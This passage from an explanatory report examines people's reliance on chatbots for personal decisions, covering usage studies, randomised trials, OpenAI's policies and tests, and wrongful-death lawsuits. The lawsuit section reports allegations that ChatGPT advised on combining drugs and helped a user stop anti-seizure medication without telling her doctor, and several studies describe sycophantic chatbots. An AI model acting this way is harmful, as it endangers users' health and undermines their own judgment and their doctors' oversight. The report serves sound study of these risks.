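The share of oracle requests among these donors rose fairly steadily over the period (r = 0.80 between the share and time). A correlation of 1 would mean that the share rose in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no straight-line trend. The correlation does not measure how steep the rise was. Decision-maker requests (r = 0.72) and interpreter requests (r = 0.92) also increased, while strategist requests declined (r = −0.63).

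The donors had ranked the ways they used AI before seeing their results. Decision-maker came fourth in their combined ranking but first in their messages. Deliberator, the role that lays out different perspectives without choosing between them, came second in their ranking and second to last in their messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. This is a serious problem for surveys of AI advice, because people may sincerely report relying on chatbots less than they do.

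Nearly all the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One "felt a little gross" about the result. Another linked the habit to stress and big decisions, when "I tend to just ask AI to make decisions for me", and said it faded once life returned to normal. That is only one person's account, but it describes the kind of trust Altman predicted. Averaging all of someone's messages would hide this kind of trust.

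Of the 52 donors, 23 said that overall they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. This does not show that the 23 were dependent on AI, because the researchers did not test whether they could cut down. The donors had also just looked at charts that described oracle use unflatteringly as "Tell me what to think or do", which may have affected their answers. Only 6 preferred an AI that leaned towards telling them what to do, while 22 preferred one that leaned towards helping them reach their own conclusions and 24 wanted an equal balance.

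Of 932 people who started the initial survey, 139 qualified, and 52 of those completed the study. To qualify, they had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and to have had more than 50 conversations. The study therefore can't show how common oracle use is in the population. Selecting people who already use chatbots for personal matters can also produce a rise on its own, since all of them must have started at some point, but it less easily explains why strategist requests fell. The chatbots changed over the same four years, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of new models from a change in people's habits.

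The labels are uncertain too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each message one of eight roles or none, and agreed with human annotators a little over 70% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other about as often, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the categories. The count may also be too low, because the researchers left out messages in which people only described their feelings or circumstances.

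### Why people ask for the decision

Cheng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with what they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages in the AI group and 11.1% in the other group. People who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to make these requests.

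The supposed human was a language model playing a person. This let the researchers use the same models in both groups, but a model answers differently when it plays a person, so some of the gap may come from the replies rather than from what people expect of a machine.

To study the chatbot's own behaviour, the researchers analysed messages from 1,015 Americans in an earlier three-week experiment, which randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic chatbot, one that challenged them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

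Flattery alone therefore can't explain the difference. People seem to ask for more verdicts when a chatbot takes a side, whether for or against them. Over the three weeks, they increasingly asked the sycophantic chatbot to interpret them and other people, and the challenging one to judge conduct. The overall effect was about one percentage point, so people still brought the balanced chatbot most of the oracle requests they brought the others.

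The researchers also found that telling a model the user wanted to work the matter out alone made it less likely to decide for them. When three commercial models had to predict the user's goal, they predicted about half the time that the user wanted a fast answer. In a further test with 200 people, participants preferred the replies that gave them a decision, but thought the other replies would better help them develop their own interpretation. Training a chatbot on users' immediate preferences would probably produce one that makes decisions for them.

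### From conversations to people

The 15% is a share of conversations, so it doesn't mean that 180 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users ask it for life advice. If 100 users each have 20 conversations a month, and 300 of those 2,000 conversations are about life advice, the 300 could come from 15 people who talk about nothing else or from all 100 asking three times each. If some people chat far more than others, even fewer than 15 could account for all 300.

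Message counts also give more weight to established users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. Anthropic filtered for unique users to avoid counting its heaviest users repeatedly, but its 6% still isn't the share of people who seek guidance, because someone who asks for guidance in one conversation out of 20 has only a 5% chance of being counted when one of their conversations is picked at random.

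Even a reliable count of the people who consult chatbots about personal decisions would not show how important each decision was or whether they trusted the answer. One person could have dozens of conversations without making a major decision, while another might ask a single question about a job and act on the reply.

A low share of conversations isn't evidence against the forecast either, because important decisions are rare. Suppose every user had 500 conversations with ChatGPT in a year, including five each about a job offer, a diagnosis and a separation. Those 15 conversations would make up only 3% of the total, even though every user had consulted ChatGPT about their most important decisions.

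## Whether reliance helps users, and what OpenAI does about it

Altman's post describes reliance as good if people's lives improve over years and bad if they want to use ChatGPT less but can't. The best experiments so far are randomised trials that lasted days or weeks. These trials assign people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the condition.

### Following the advice

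The largest trial comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people representative of the British public and had each talk for 20 minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o. In eight of the nine conditions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. In the ninth, the control, they talked about their hobbies. The eight conditions varied in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete suggestions and whether they included personal information about the participant.

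Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, who also received suggestions from GPT-4o. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two variations made no clear difference.

People were not noticeably warier when more depended on the advice. An automated grader rated how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each suggestion was, and more than 60% of people followed even the high-stakes ones. When the problem was very severe, 62% followed the advice. But most participants brought fairly minor problems, so the trial provides much less evidence about people's most important decisions.

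The advice did not measurably improve people's well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. The researchers combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true in the hobby group for advice about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

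The trial didn't compare chatbot users with people who went without a chatbot or asked a friend, so it can't show whether AI advice is better than either alternative. Three weeks is also a short time for good advice to produce results. Someone who sensibly decided to change careers might still be applying for jobs.

Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that. They had only one session, with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, nearly a year older than the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. The researchers had told them to treat the advice with caution, and a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial tested something safer than ordinary ChatGPT. Only 0.09% of replies were potentially harmful, but without the filter 22 people, about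 1% of the sample, would have received at least one.

### Five days of advice

Regular use may affect people differently from a single session. In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues), a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, a second group's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's had a profile drawn from a long survey.

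In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation had little effect on these changes, and repeated use seems to have mattered more, although Altman had singled out ChatGPT's memory when he described young people's reliance in May 2025. On the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing than others to take its advice. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, so the researchers suspect that its instructions to personalise put people off.

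Memory may still have had some effect. The rate at which people disclosed personal information grew faster in the memory group than in the group without memory, and in a separate task the memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

More troublingly, after five days, participants in the memory and no-memory groups felt less comfortable than before about asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so people are less inclined to put it in a friend's place. That is a guess, and the decline is uncertain evidence of harm from chatbots because every group used one. Five days of talking about difficult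 relationships might make anyone less keen to raise them with a friend.

If the decline is real and lasts, it would be an early sign of a chatbot taking the place of other people, a kind of dependence that Altman's test could miss. The study did not establish whether anyone's life got better or worse.

### Giving ChatGPT up for two weeks

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, reports a Stanford-led trial released in November 2026. The researchers asked 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, assigning 306 to stop for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

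Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. People in the two-week group also met more people in person and felt better supported, without working noticeably less. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. Their emotional state and broader psychological well-being did not change significantly.

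Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Zhao and colleagues think AI may displace small exchanges that happen when people need help, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In written answers at the end, 7.7% of the two-week group's responses mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI.

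That explanation is plausible, but participants knew which group they were in and could probably guess what the researchers expected. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. If the people who dropped out differed from those who stayed, that could have shifted a small effect, but the researchers adjusted for this and got similar results.

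The trial provides little evidence on whether people can cut back when they want to, which is the other half of Altman's test. Participants had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who felt unable to stop probably didn't join. Of the 306 people assigned to give it up for two weeks, 263 finished, and 214 of those complied fully. The other 49 may have found it hard to stop, or may have needed ChatGPT for work and decided that $80 wasn't worth it. Some chat donors in Cheng and colleagues' study wanted to use AI less, but that doesn't settle the question either.

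### OpenAI's rule on personal decisions

Six days before Altman's post, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that ChatGPT should help users with high-stakes personal decisions by asking questions and weighing the pros and cons with them, rather than giving them an answer. The company called this "guiding—not deciding" and said the new behaviour would arrive soon. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

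The rule addresses a harm that Altman's test leaves out, the loss of one's own judgment. To follow it, OpenAI would have to resist what users like, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment preferred replies that decided for them. Training a model to follow such a rule is also harder than stating it. OpenAI's later tests, described below, don't measure how often ChatGPT still tells people what to do in high-stakes personal decisions, because they have no category for them.

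On the same page, OpenAI said it judges success less by time spent than by whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes this to show that ChatGPT is useful, though someone who wants to stop using it and can't will also return every day.

### OpenAI's estimates and tests

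In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many people were at risk, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares come to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, though the groups overlap.

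The first figure fits Altman's remark in August that "way under" 1% of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, though it comes from the same company. OpenAI warned that such rare signs are hard to count, because a detector sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag many false ones. It also said its estimates could change materially as its methods improved. The category is narrow too, since it is meant to cover attachment that comes at the expense of a user's relationships, obligations or well-being. It might miss a person who asks ChatGPT to settle every decision but feels little attachment to it.

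OpenAI had by then updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. In an addendum on the update, OpenAI said it tests for emotional reliance by checking whether the model's output breaks its policies on "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable results rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired answers about emotional reliance from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics they judged, so experts often differ on what makes a good reply.

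Later measures mostly concerned crises and teenagers. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Parents already received such notices about their teenagers. OpenAI also developed safety summaries to help its models recognise dangers that emerge gradually, but only for self-harm and harm to others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of reviewers at the company that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

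The August 2026 version of ChatGPT scored slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor. In simulated conversations with difficult users, 96.1% of its messages complied with policy, down from 98.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI treated the two versions as comparable on this measure. It reported a significant decline on self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on any of these subjects in experiments with the live product. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) set out the principle that the company's models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. The new model did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in tests designed for under-18s.

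None of these figures measures the long-term well-being that Altman named in the post. The tests grade ChatGPT's replies, and the estimates count people who show warning signs in a given week. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT every few days whether to stay in a job. Each reply could be balanced, kind and within policy, and so score well on OpenAI's tests, yet after a year the person might still be in the job, unhappy, and have discussed it with nobody else.

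OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that a central question at the company is how to favour "long-term value over short-term satisfaction" when users can customise their chatbot. She compared unlimited customisation to editing her husband so that he always agreed with her. OpenAI could partly answer this question with the experiments it already runs. It compares versions of ChatGPT on live users to look for bad replies, and it could ask the same users months later how satisfied they were with their lives. Their answers could at least show which version served them better.

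### The lawsuits

Trials that screen out dangerous replies can't show what happens when a user receives one, but several families say they have seen the consequences. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, sued OpenAI. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT had advised him on how to end his life. More suits followed in November, as Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that in one wrongful-death case over an American teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help.

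In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, 19, sued OpenAI and Altman over his death from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. They allege that he used ChatGPT for guidance on combining drugs and that it encouraged him to take the Xanax, Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the chats involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer public, according to Particle.news's *Family Sues OpenAI Over Teen’s Overdose, Seeks to Halt ChatGPT Health*.

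The case closest to the life decisions in Altman's post is that of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, from 400 milligrams to zero, and that this contributed to her death. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court had yet tested the claim about what caused her death. The parents also allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing the schedule for reducing her dose, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

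*Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Wan's reliance on ChatGPT. Her seizures had kept her mostly at home, and by 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, which she said she saw "as a friend". She consulted it about her relationships and her health, and used it to draft messages asking her doctor for less of an antidepressant. When she asked whether they could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor, it reportedly replied that they absolutely could.

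If the allegations are true, the chatbot did the opposite of what OpenAI had said it should do. In August 2025 the company described good medical help as ChatGPT explaining lab results and suggesting questions for the user's doctor. But a lawsuit gives one side's account, and a handful of deaths can't show how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice or how often it persuades someone to see a doctor in time.

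By late February 2026, a California court had combined several of the mental-health cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out important circumstances. The Wan case was still at its first stage when the reports appeared in late October.

### What Altman has said since

Since August 2025, Altman has said less about personal advice than about relationships with chatbots. His February 2026 remarks on the TBPN podcast were about attachment, but people can follow a chatbot's advice without being attached to it.

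In November 2026 Altman joined a public argument among AI leaders over whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He supported keeping humans in charge, according to Axios. That position is similar to his worry in July 2025 about a president who can only follow an AI's recommendations. But it concerns who governs society, so it doesn't show whether he is still uneasy about someone asking ChatGPT whether to leave a job or a marriage.
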